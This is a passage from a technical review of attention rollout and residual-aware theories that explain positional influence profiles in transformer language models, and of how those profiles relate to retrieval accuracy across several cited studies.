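How a route is scored matters less. The widest path, which uses only the weakest link of the best route, statistically tied with RIFT in four of the nine sets and trailed by at most 0.06 in the others. Even the largest attention weight that the final position gives a token in any layer came within 0.05 of RIFT in three sets, though it trailed by up to 0.20 in the others. These comparisons were not planned in advance.

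For the token that held the answer, the best route in 94–100% of the prompts stayed at the token's own position for several layers, then made a single jump to the final position. In the retrieval tasks, 87% of the jumps in Qwen3 occurred at a single layer (layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger ones). This suggests that the model reads the answer mainly at that layer, but Jin and colleagues did not confirm this by intervening there.

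They suggest that content travels along a few strong routes, while the many weak routes add up to an effect of position. In a real network, the weak routes' contributions may partly cancel, which would explain why rollout gives those routes too much weight. Nobody has shown that this is the reason.

### Why the average-profile theory survives

The effect of replacing a token barely depended on its position, since the relevant tokens could be almost anywhere in the prompt. In each set, the correlation between token distance and replacement effect was only about −0.2 to 0.1. A theory that predicts only the average influence at each position gives every prompt of the same length the same ranking, so it would rank tokens poorly here even if its averages were perfect. In ordinary web text, average influence can still vary strongly with position, because the words just before the prediction often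 matter most.

The rollout in the test also used λ = 1/2 in every layer. In a 28-layer network this gives a total mixing of 14, so rollout assigns most of the influence to the early tokens. The theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues instead relies on adaptive rollout, which measures λ separately in each layer. Jin and colleagues did not test adaptive rollout, so their results are evidence against using fixed rollout to predict influence within a single prompt, but not against using adaptive rollout to predict average influence.

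Lower values of λ would weaken the position effect, but they may not make rollout as accurate as RIFT. When the total mixing is small, a backward walk rarely takes more than one attention step, so the share of any earlier token j is approximately

Σ λ_l A_l(t, j)

where t is the final position and the sum runs over the layers l. This is a weighted sum of the direct attention from the final position to the token. The plain average of that attention over layers trailed RIFT significantly in eight of the nine sets.

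The comparison also depends on how influence is measured. Jin and colleagues repeated the retrieval comparison with two gradient measures, which are closer to the one Herasimchyk and colleagues mainly use. RIFT led in six of the seven sets on one measure and five on the other. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, rollout matched or beat RIFT in some sets. So part of rollout's disadvantage is specific to large changes, such as replacing a word.

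### Other tests with a causal mask

In an early attempt to use rollout in a generative model, *AtMan* (2023) also found a position effect, but at the other end. For prompts containing images, rollout produced large false signals at the last two pieces of the image, possibly because of the causal mask. This version of rollout combined attention only from the positions of the target text, which came after the image, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the later tests.

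*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports rollout's best result in language models. The experiment replaced the information passing from selected tokens to the final position with information from another run, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. Rollout's ranking of the tokens correlated with these drops at 0.49 in GPT-J 6B and 0.47 in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 0.4 for simple gradients. This intervention changes the connections into the final position, so it is closer to what attention weights describe than replacing a word is. The paper's own method reached 0.78 and 0.75, but it includes the measured effect of masking each token, an advantage over any method based on attention alone.

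A second experiment in the same paper placed an irrelevant story before the passage that contained the answer. The score was the share of influence on the relevant words minus the share on the story. Rollout did worst of the ten methods, with scores between −0.52 and −0.39. It would score this way if it favored early tokens, because the story always came first. The paper reports scores of up to 5.10 for its own method, but a difference between non-negative shares that sum to 1 can't exceed 1, so its numbers for this experiment are hard to interpret.

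*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rollout can locate the answer to a question within a text, using Llama 3.1 8B and 350 questions from a later version of SQuAD. On a scale where 1 means that the answer's tokens rank above all others, rollout scored 0.147, random ranking 0.113, and the paper's own method 0.601. For each token, that method takes the strongest direct attention from the output position in each layer, over all heads, and multiplies these values across layers. Like RIFT, it does well without adding up indirect routes.

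They also tested the rankings by removing tokens from the text, because a method can find the answer without measuring influence. If a ranking is good, removing the tokens it ranks highest should disrupt the model's predictions much more than removing those it ranks lowest. The difference, in a measure based on the probability the model assigns to the text, was 0.04 for rollout, 0.12 for their method and close to zero for random rankings, so rollout's ranking did contain some information about influence.

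The weakest result comes from Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They removed one sentence at a time from 3,270 prompts with true-or-false questions and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer "true". Rollout with λ = 1/2 explained a median of 0.3% of the variation in these changes, and 0.1% when they removed single words. Direct attention from the final position explained 0.2% when they removed sentences.

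This test is much harder than the others. Chlenski and colleagues wanted to know whether an open model can explain a closed one, so they compared rollout in one model with the effects of removing tokens in another. They also kept the sign of each change, which a method with only positive scores cannot predict, and pooled all the prompts instead of ranking tokens within each one. Rollout scores were very similar across models, with a median of 86% shared variation. This agreement is not evidence that the scores reflect influence, because scores that mainly followed token position would agree just as well.

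## What a good match does and does not show

In the revised version of their theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared adaptive rollout with gradient influence for ten language models on FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Wikipedia. With 256-token prompts, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and measured profiles ranged from 0.02 to 0.19 and averaged 0.09. The average distance was 0.62 for attention-only rollout and 0.60 for fixed rollout. Adaptive rollout was closer to the measured profile than either in all 30 comparisons.

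These two alternative predictions are easy to beat because both put almost all of the influence on the first few tokens. A prediction can do far better than them and still miss much of what it should explain.

### Comparison with simpler predictions

The simplest alternative is a flat profile, which gives every position the same share of influence. We can use the published distances to estimate how far it would be from the measured influence. The distance between attention-only rollout and the measured influence is about 0.62, which is roughly the measured influence's average position on a scale from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last. A flat profile has an average position of 0.5, so its distance from the measured influence is at least the difference between the two averages, 0.12.

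Adaptive rollout's average of 0.09 is slightly better than the flat profile's minimum of 0.12. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, adaptive rollout is closer to the measured profile than a flat one could be, although in two of these the margin is only 0.01, which could come from rounding. In the other 13, the published figures aren't enough to tell which is closer. These include all five RoPE models on DCLM-Baseline and four of the five on FineWeb-Edu. The flat profile may well do worse than 0.12, but checking this requires the measured profiles.

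A small distance also doesn't imply that the prediction has the right shape. Suppose the measured shares at five positions are (0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40). This is a pronounced U-shape, with 70% of the influence at the two ends, yet a flat profile is only 0.10 away from it. Herasimchyk and colleagues note this limit. To infer that one profile is U-shaped because another is, they require a bound on the error in each part of the input that is smaller than the height difference between the ends and the middle.

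Errors about primacy add especially little to the Wasserstein distance. If the first tenth of the prompt has 15% of the influence and a prediction moves 5 percentage points of it into the next tenth, the first tenth no longer stands out. The distance rises by only about 0.005, because that influence moves only a tenth of the prompt's length.

The evidence is stronger for long prompts. With 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, the average position of influence in the five RoPE models is 0.67 to 0.76 by the same estimate, so a flat profile is at least 0.17 to 0.26 away from the measured one. Adaptive rollout is closer in all five models, at 0.04 to 0.12. For some of the ALiBi models, though, measuring λ helps little at this length. The distance from the measured profile is 0.15 with fixed rollout and 0.14 with adaptive rollout for BLOOM 7B, and 0.18 and 0.16 for MPT 7B. Measuring λ helps much more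 for the deeper MPT 30B (0.45 with fixed rollout, 0.07 with adaptive) and BLOOM 176B (0.49 and 0.16).

The first version of the paper also reported Spearman correlations for the five ALiBi models. The rule "later tokens matter more" is a useful baseline for these. We expect attention-only rollout to fall steadily from the first token to the last at these depths. If it does, the rule ranks the tokens in exactly the opposite order, so its correlation with measured influence would be that of attention-only rollout with the sign reversed, or 0.35 to 0.83.

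The first version had two adaptive predictions, one without content and one that added content's average effect on attention scores. The prediction without content averages 0.76 over the 15 combinations of model and text collection, against 0.54 for the rule. The rule does better in three combinations: Falcon 7B on DCLM-Baseline (0.81 against 0.62) and on Wikipedia (0.83 against 0.61), and MPT 30B on Wikipedia (0.68 against 0.48). The prediction with content beats the rule in all 15, but for BLOOM 7B it leads by only 0.06 to 0.08.

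A rank correlation barely reflects whether the rule captures primacy. Suppose the first of 256 tokens has the most influence, and influence rises steadily from the second token to the last. The rule ranks the first token lowest instead of highest, but its correlation with this profile is still 0.98 because the first token is only one of 256 positions.

Neighbouring positions are also not independent data points. An average over 1,000 prompts changes smoothly along most of the input, so a prediction that is right at one position will usually be about right at the next. Two smooth curves can have a very high correlation over 256 positions even if they share only a general slope. A significance test that treated the positions as separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence. The 30 comparisons overlap too, since they reuse ten models from five families, and four of the ten are Qwen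 models.

As a further baseline, researchers could average the measured profiles of nine models and use the result to predict the tenth. This would test whether the theory captures differences between models. The models seem similar enough for this baseline to do well, even though it doesn't explain how influence arises. On FineWeb-Edu, their average positions of influence lie between 0.58 and 0.66. If the baseline came closer to the measured profiles than adaptive rollout, the theory would still describe what these models have in common, but we could learn little from its λ values about how they differ.

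### How much depends on the formula for λ

The attention weight λ of a layer should express how large the attention output is compared with the state the residual connection carries, and more than one formula does this. The first version of the paper divided the length of the attention output by the sum of that length and the length of the residual state. The revised version uses the norm-Shapley coefficient, which also accounts for whether the attention output reinforces the residual state or cancels part of it. It averages the length of the attention output and the change in the residual state's length when the layer adds that output, then divides this average by the length of the sum.

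Suppose the old state has length 10 and the attention output has length 2. The first formula gives λ = 0.17 whatever their directions. Norm-Shapley gives 0.17 if they point the same way, 0.11 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Over 30 layers, total mixing is 5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, a large enough difference to change the profile considerably.

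Herasimchyk and colleagues ran both formulas on the ten models with prompts from FineWeb-Edu:

| Model | Position scheme | First formula | Norm-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | ALiBi | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| MPT 7B | ALiBi | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| MPT 30B | ALiBi | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM 176B | ALiBi | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RoPE | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | RoPE | 0.38 | 0.11 |
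| Qwen2.5 72B | RoPE | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | RoPE | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| SmolLM3 3B | RoPE | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Norm-Shapley improves the prediction for every RoPE model but worsens it for three of the five ALiBi models. With the first formula, the theory fails for four of the five RoPE models, because a flat profile would have been closer to the measured one. A flat profile can be at most about 0.27 away from a measured profile whose average position is between 0.59 and 0.63, and the first formula's predictions for these four models are further away than that. The flat profile is furthest away when all the influence sits at a single position or is divided between the two ends.

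There are good reasons to prefer norm-Shapley apart from these results. A formula that uses only lengths can't distinguish an attention output that cancels part of the old state from one that strengthens it. But Herasimchyk and colleagues also cite the lower average distance in its favour. When researchers compare two formulas on a set of models, the winner's score on those models is likely to overstate somewhat how well it would do on others. The remedy, which Jin and colleagues used for single prompts, is to settle the formula first and then measure influence in new models.

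The attention matrices are also built differently for ALiBi and RoPE models. For ALiBi models, the revised version uses the distance penalties alone, as if the words had no effect on attention. The same approach would give RoPE models uniform attention, so for them Herasimchyk and colleagues score each position by how much the length of the attention output would fall without that position's contribution. The theory therefore uses far more information about a RoPE model than about an ALiBi model, so similar distances for the two groups don't mean that it explains them equally well.

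Dropping the content term affects how well the prediction matches the measurements for some models. The first version of the paper used the first formula for λ and the average effect of content, and its prediction was within 0.01 of the measured profile of BLOOM 176B on FineWeb-Edu. The revised prediction uses neither and is 0.11 away. For Falcon 7B, the revision reduced the gap from 0.16 to 0.03.

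Other choices hardly matter. Strictly, to get the average profile over many prompts, one should calculate a rollout for each prompt and average the results. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead average λ and the attention matrices first and then multiply once, which is much simpler. They found that this made a difference of at most 0.0064.

### The charge of circularity

Chowdhury calls the residual-aware theory's argument "partially circular". The theory attributes the U-shape to the architecture, but it takes λ from trained models. Training may have produced the λ values that lead to a U-shape, in which case the architecture alone would not explain it.

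Herasimchyk and colleagues say that they use no measurement of influence to make the prediction. They calculate λ and the attention matrices from quantities they record while the model processes text, without using gradients or blanking out tokens, and they fit no parameter to the measured profiles. This answers the objection that the comparison is rigged, because the product of those matrices doesn't have to resemble the measured profile, as the poor results with the first formula for λ show.

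A good match with a trained model doesn't answer Chowdhury's objection, which is about the cause of the U-shape. It shows that the recorded quantities are enough to predict the model's profile. To attribute the profile to the architecture, researchers would also have to show that those quantities don't depend on training.

The objection applies more strongly to the RoPE models than to the ALiBi models. The only learned input to the ALiBi predictions is λ, a single number per layer, which makes 36 numbers for Falcon 7B. The RoPE predictions also use attention matrices from the trained model, so most of their input could be a product of training. The first version of the paper, which claimed that the architecture alone produces a U-shape, tested only ALiBi models.

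Chowdhury's own evidence suggests that training contributes, since Qwen2's broad rise at the end appeared only with training. But Chowdhury's formula has the same problem, because its one adjustable number must also be set somehow. A cleaner test would record λ and the attention matrices in one model before training and at several points during it, predict the profile each time, and compare it with the influence measured at that point. This would show when each end of the profile rises and whether λ or the attention matrices cause the rise.

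We should expect some agreement between rollout and gradients even if they share no measurements. If a layer's attention output is small compared with the state it is added to, a small change that travels through attention will usually have a small effect too. In a network that kept its attention weights fixed and did nothing else to the states, the gradient would be a product of nearly the same matrices, with the value matrices included. The match shows that the parts rollout ignores, above all the feed-forward blocks and the changes in attention itself, don't distort the average profile very much. This is a substantial finding because those parts could have distorted it. The comparison with blank-out, from which adaptive rollout differs by 0.10 on average, supports the finding.

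### Changing the strength of attention

An intervention can test whether λ controls the profile or only correlates with it. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the attention output of every layer by 0.8 or by 1.2 in three ALiBi and three RoPE models, leaving the residual connection unchanged. They first calculated what λ should become in each layer and reran the rollout with the new λ values and the original attention matrices. They then measured gradient influence on the same 1,024 prompts with and without the change.

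Weaker attention should lower λ and move influence from the beginning of the prompt to the end, and stronger attention should do the reverse. The test measured two quantities, the combined share of the first 26 positions and that of the last 26, for six models and two factors, giving 24 predictions. The measured change had the predicted direction in all 24. In four cases the 95% confidence interval included zero, so the true change could have been zero or slightly in the other direction.

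The sizes agree much less well. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of the last 26 positions when attention is multiplied by 0.8.

| Model | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B | +8.4 | +2.3 |
| MPT 7B | +8.9 | +1.6 |
| Falcon 7B | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +5.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +7.0 | +2.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +9.6 | +0.9 |

The theory predicts an average change of 7.5 points, but the average measured change is 1.6, about a fifth of that. It fits Falcon 7B's unmodified profile very well, at a distance of 0.03, yet hardly any of the change it predicted for that model took place. Predictions for the beginning of the prompt were smaller and more accurate. For BLOOM 7B, the share of the first 26 positions fell by 0.7 points, compared with a predicted fall of 1.2. For MPT 7B with stronger attention, it rose by 1.4 points, compared with a predicted rise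 of 1.1.

Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the prediction holding the attention matrices fixed, while the intervention also changes the later states and the attention weights calculated from them. A further reason is that the intervention shrinks the old state, which by the later layers consists partly of the attention outputs of earlier layers. Suppose a state of length 10 contains 9 units from earlier attention, a new attention output adds 2, and everything points in the same direction. Then λ is 2/12, or 0.167. The prediction treats each layer as if only the new output were multiplied by 0.8, which would lower λ to 1.6/11.6, or 0.138. But the earlier outputs shrink too, so the state has length 8.2 and λ is 1.6/9.8, or 0.163, almost the same as before the intervention. Real states also contain the output of the feed-forward blocks, so this offsetting effect will be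 weaker than in the example, but it works in the same direction in every layer after the first.

The 24 correct directions are weaker evidence than they appear. The shares at the two ends tend to move in opposite directions, and so do the effects of 0.8 and 1.2, so the experiment is closer to six independent tests than to 24. The directions can also be predicted without the detailed theory. Any account that includes a residual connection implies that a model taking in less from other positions will depend more on what is already at the final one.

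Still, the experiment goes beyond comparing profiles, because it changes the supposed cause and observes the effect. It used moderate factors because the same change in every layer adds up over the depth of the network, and larger factors may leave a model that no longer behaves like the original. With the factors used, the models kept the same most probable next token on 83–94% of prompts. The evidence supports the claim that the strength of attention shifts influence between the ends of the input, but it doesn't justify using the theory to calculate how far a given change to a model would shift that influence.

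### Other explanations of the same profile

Several causes can produce recency, and rollout doesn't separate all of them. One is normalisation, which rescales the states before each attention step. Rollout has no separate term for it, but in the first version of their paper, Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that λ captures its effect indirectly, because λ depends on the size of the attention output.

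Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, show that layer normalisation, a common form of this rescaling, produces a bias toward recent tokens even in transformers without any position scheme. They start from a conflict between analyses of attention with a causal mask, such as that of Wu and colleagues, which predict a preference for early tokens, and experiments with complete transformer layers, which found that attention favours recent ones. They also find it necessary to consider residual connections and the distribution of the input vectors, both of which could change the strength of the bias.

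Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute recency to residual connections and position schemes. If normalisation also makes attention favour recent tokens, the attention matrices recorded from a RoPE model already include that effect, and the rollout will fit without showing where the preference came from. In an ALiBi model, the matrices contain only the distance penalty, so the prediction would miss any effect of normalisation on attention, which might account for some of the remaining error. The two explanations are compatible, and the profile alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

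Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found evidence that the profile doesn't depend on the text in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. They studied GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, moving a ten-word window through each text one word at a time. Every word appeared once in each of the ten positions, so differences between positions could not come from differences between words. They measured importance with layer conductance, a method related to integrated gradients that calculates how much each position's state in a given layer contributes to the final prediction.

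The profiles of eight natural texts and one text with its words shuffled all correlated with one another above 0.99. This is strong evidence against meaning or grammar as the source of the average profile, though not against training. A correlation this high is also easier to get than it looks, because each profile has only ten points. If one point is much larger than the rest, as the last one is in the upper layers, almost any two profiles with that peak will have a correlation near 1.

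Rahimi and colleagues also found that recency increased from layer to layer in all four models, as the theory predicts. In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions had 30–40% of the importance (an even division would give them 20%), and in the final layer almost all of it was on the last word. This is compatible with Herasimchyk and colleagues' proof that additional layers move influence towards the beginning, because Rahimi and colleagues measured how much the state at each position in a given layer matters for the output, and a state in an upper layer has few layers left in which to reach the final position. In terms of the backward walk, lower layers show where the walk is after more steps. Each step either stays at the same position or moves to an earlier one, so importance should be closer to the end of the text in upper layers than in lower ones.

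They also found that, in all four models, function words such as "the" and "of" had more of their importance in the last positions, and less in the first, than nouns and verbs did. Since function words help determine which word can come next, it makes sense that they matter most just before the prediction. An average profile combines these patterns, so it depends partly on the mix of words in the text. A theory that contains only positions can't explain the difference between kinds of word.

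Training may also lead a model to favour the ends of its input. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) describe poor use of the middle as emerging from the demands of retrieving information. Herasimchyk and colleagues call this a functional explanation because it concerns what the pattern is useful for, while their own account concerns how the architecture produces it. The experiment by Wu and colleagues also suggests that training matters, since the dip in the middle appeared only when the training data placed the relevant item at the beginning or the end.

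Both explanations could be true. An architecture may make the ends easier to use from the start, and training on text where the ends are useful may then strengthen the model's tendency to use them. Separating the two effects would require training the same architecture on texts in which different positions are useful and measuring how the profile changes. Adaptive rollout could help by showing whether training had changed λ, the attention matrices or both. But if it fitted all the resulting models equally well, the fit would not favour either explanation.

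### Influence and accuracy on a task

Most interest in position bias comes from the "Lost in the Middle" effect, which Nelson Liu and colleagues described in a 2024 paper of that name. They gave models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. According to Chowdhury, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, and both GPT-3.5 and Claude did much worse when the answer was in the middle.

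In a review of later work, Rahimi and colleagues report that the shape and severity of the effect vary substantially between models. Some show the U-shape, while others do best with information near the end. The results also change with the task and the length of the context. Rahimi and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because accuracy depends on how hard the task is and how hard it is to handle a long context, as well as on any built-in preference for certain positions.

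Chowdhury and Herasimchyk and colleagues both cite Lost in the Middle as motivation for their theories, but neither claims to predict it. Chowdhury states that the paper doesn't treat the measured gradients as a measure of retrieval accuracy, but elsewhere calls retrieval from the middle "structurally hostile". Herasimchyk and colleagues present the U-shaped profile as a structural explanation of the effect, but add that task performance depends on what the model has learned, which their theory doesn't include.

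The same influence can produce different accuracy curves, depending on how hard the question is. Suppose a sentence containing the answer adds 6 to the correct word's logit when it is at the beginning of a prompt, but only 2 when it is in the middle. On an easy question, where the strongest wrong answer would otherwise lead by 1, the model answers correctly in both cases, and its accuracy curve is flat. On a harder question, where the wrong answer would otherwise lead by 3, the model answers correctly only when the sentence is at the beginning.

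The influence and accuracy curves also differ in scale. In the trained Qwen2 that Chowdhury measured, influence was about 1,000 times as high at the peak of the profile as at its lowest point. If accuracy were proportional to influence, a model that answered 90% of questions correctly at its best position would answer fewer than one in a thousand correctly at its worst. Evidently, a token with a tiny share of the influence can still decide an answer.

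The profiles also show how strong a token's influence is, but not whether it improves the output. A distracting sentence near the end of a prompt may strongly influence the answer and make it worse, just as the plural noun "cabinets" can interfere with predicting a singular verb. More influence at a position therefore helps only if the relevant information is there and the model uses it correctly.

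A question can also direct the model's attention to one passage, wherever it is in the prompt. For example, a token's position made little difference in the lookup prompts of Jin and colleagues. Those prompts were short, so a bias toward the beginning and end might still matter in a long document, where a relevant sentence is one of thousands.

Some evidence suggests that correcting a bias in attention can improve accuracy. Chowdhury describes work by Hsieh and colleagues (2024), who found that models attend more to the beginning and end of their input, whether or not the content there is relevant. When the researchers subtracted this positional bias from the attention weights, the models used the middle of the input significantly better. The experiment supports a causal link between attention and accuracy, but it changed attention directly and didn't test whether an influence profile predicts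 the gain.

To establish that link for influence, researchers would need to measure the influence and accuracy curves in the same models, with the same prompts, at the lengths where accuracy falls. The influence profile would be a useful predictor of performance if models with a deeper dip in influence also had a deeper dip in accuracy, and if changing λ to raise the middle of the influence curve also raised the middle of the accuracy curve. The rescaling experiment comes closest, but it recorded only influence and whether the most probable next token stayed the same.
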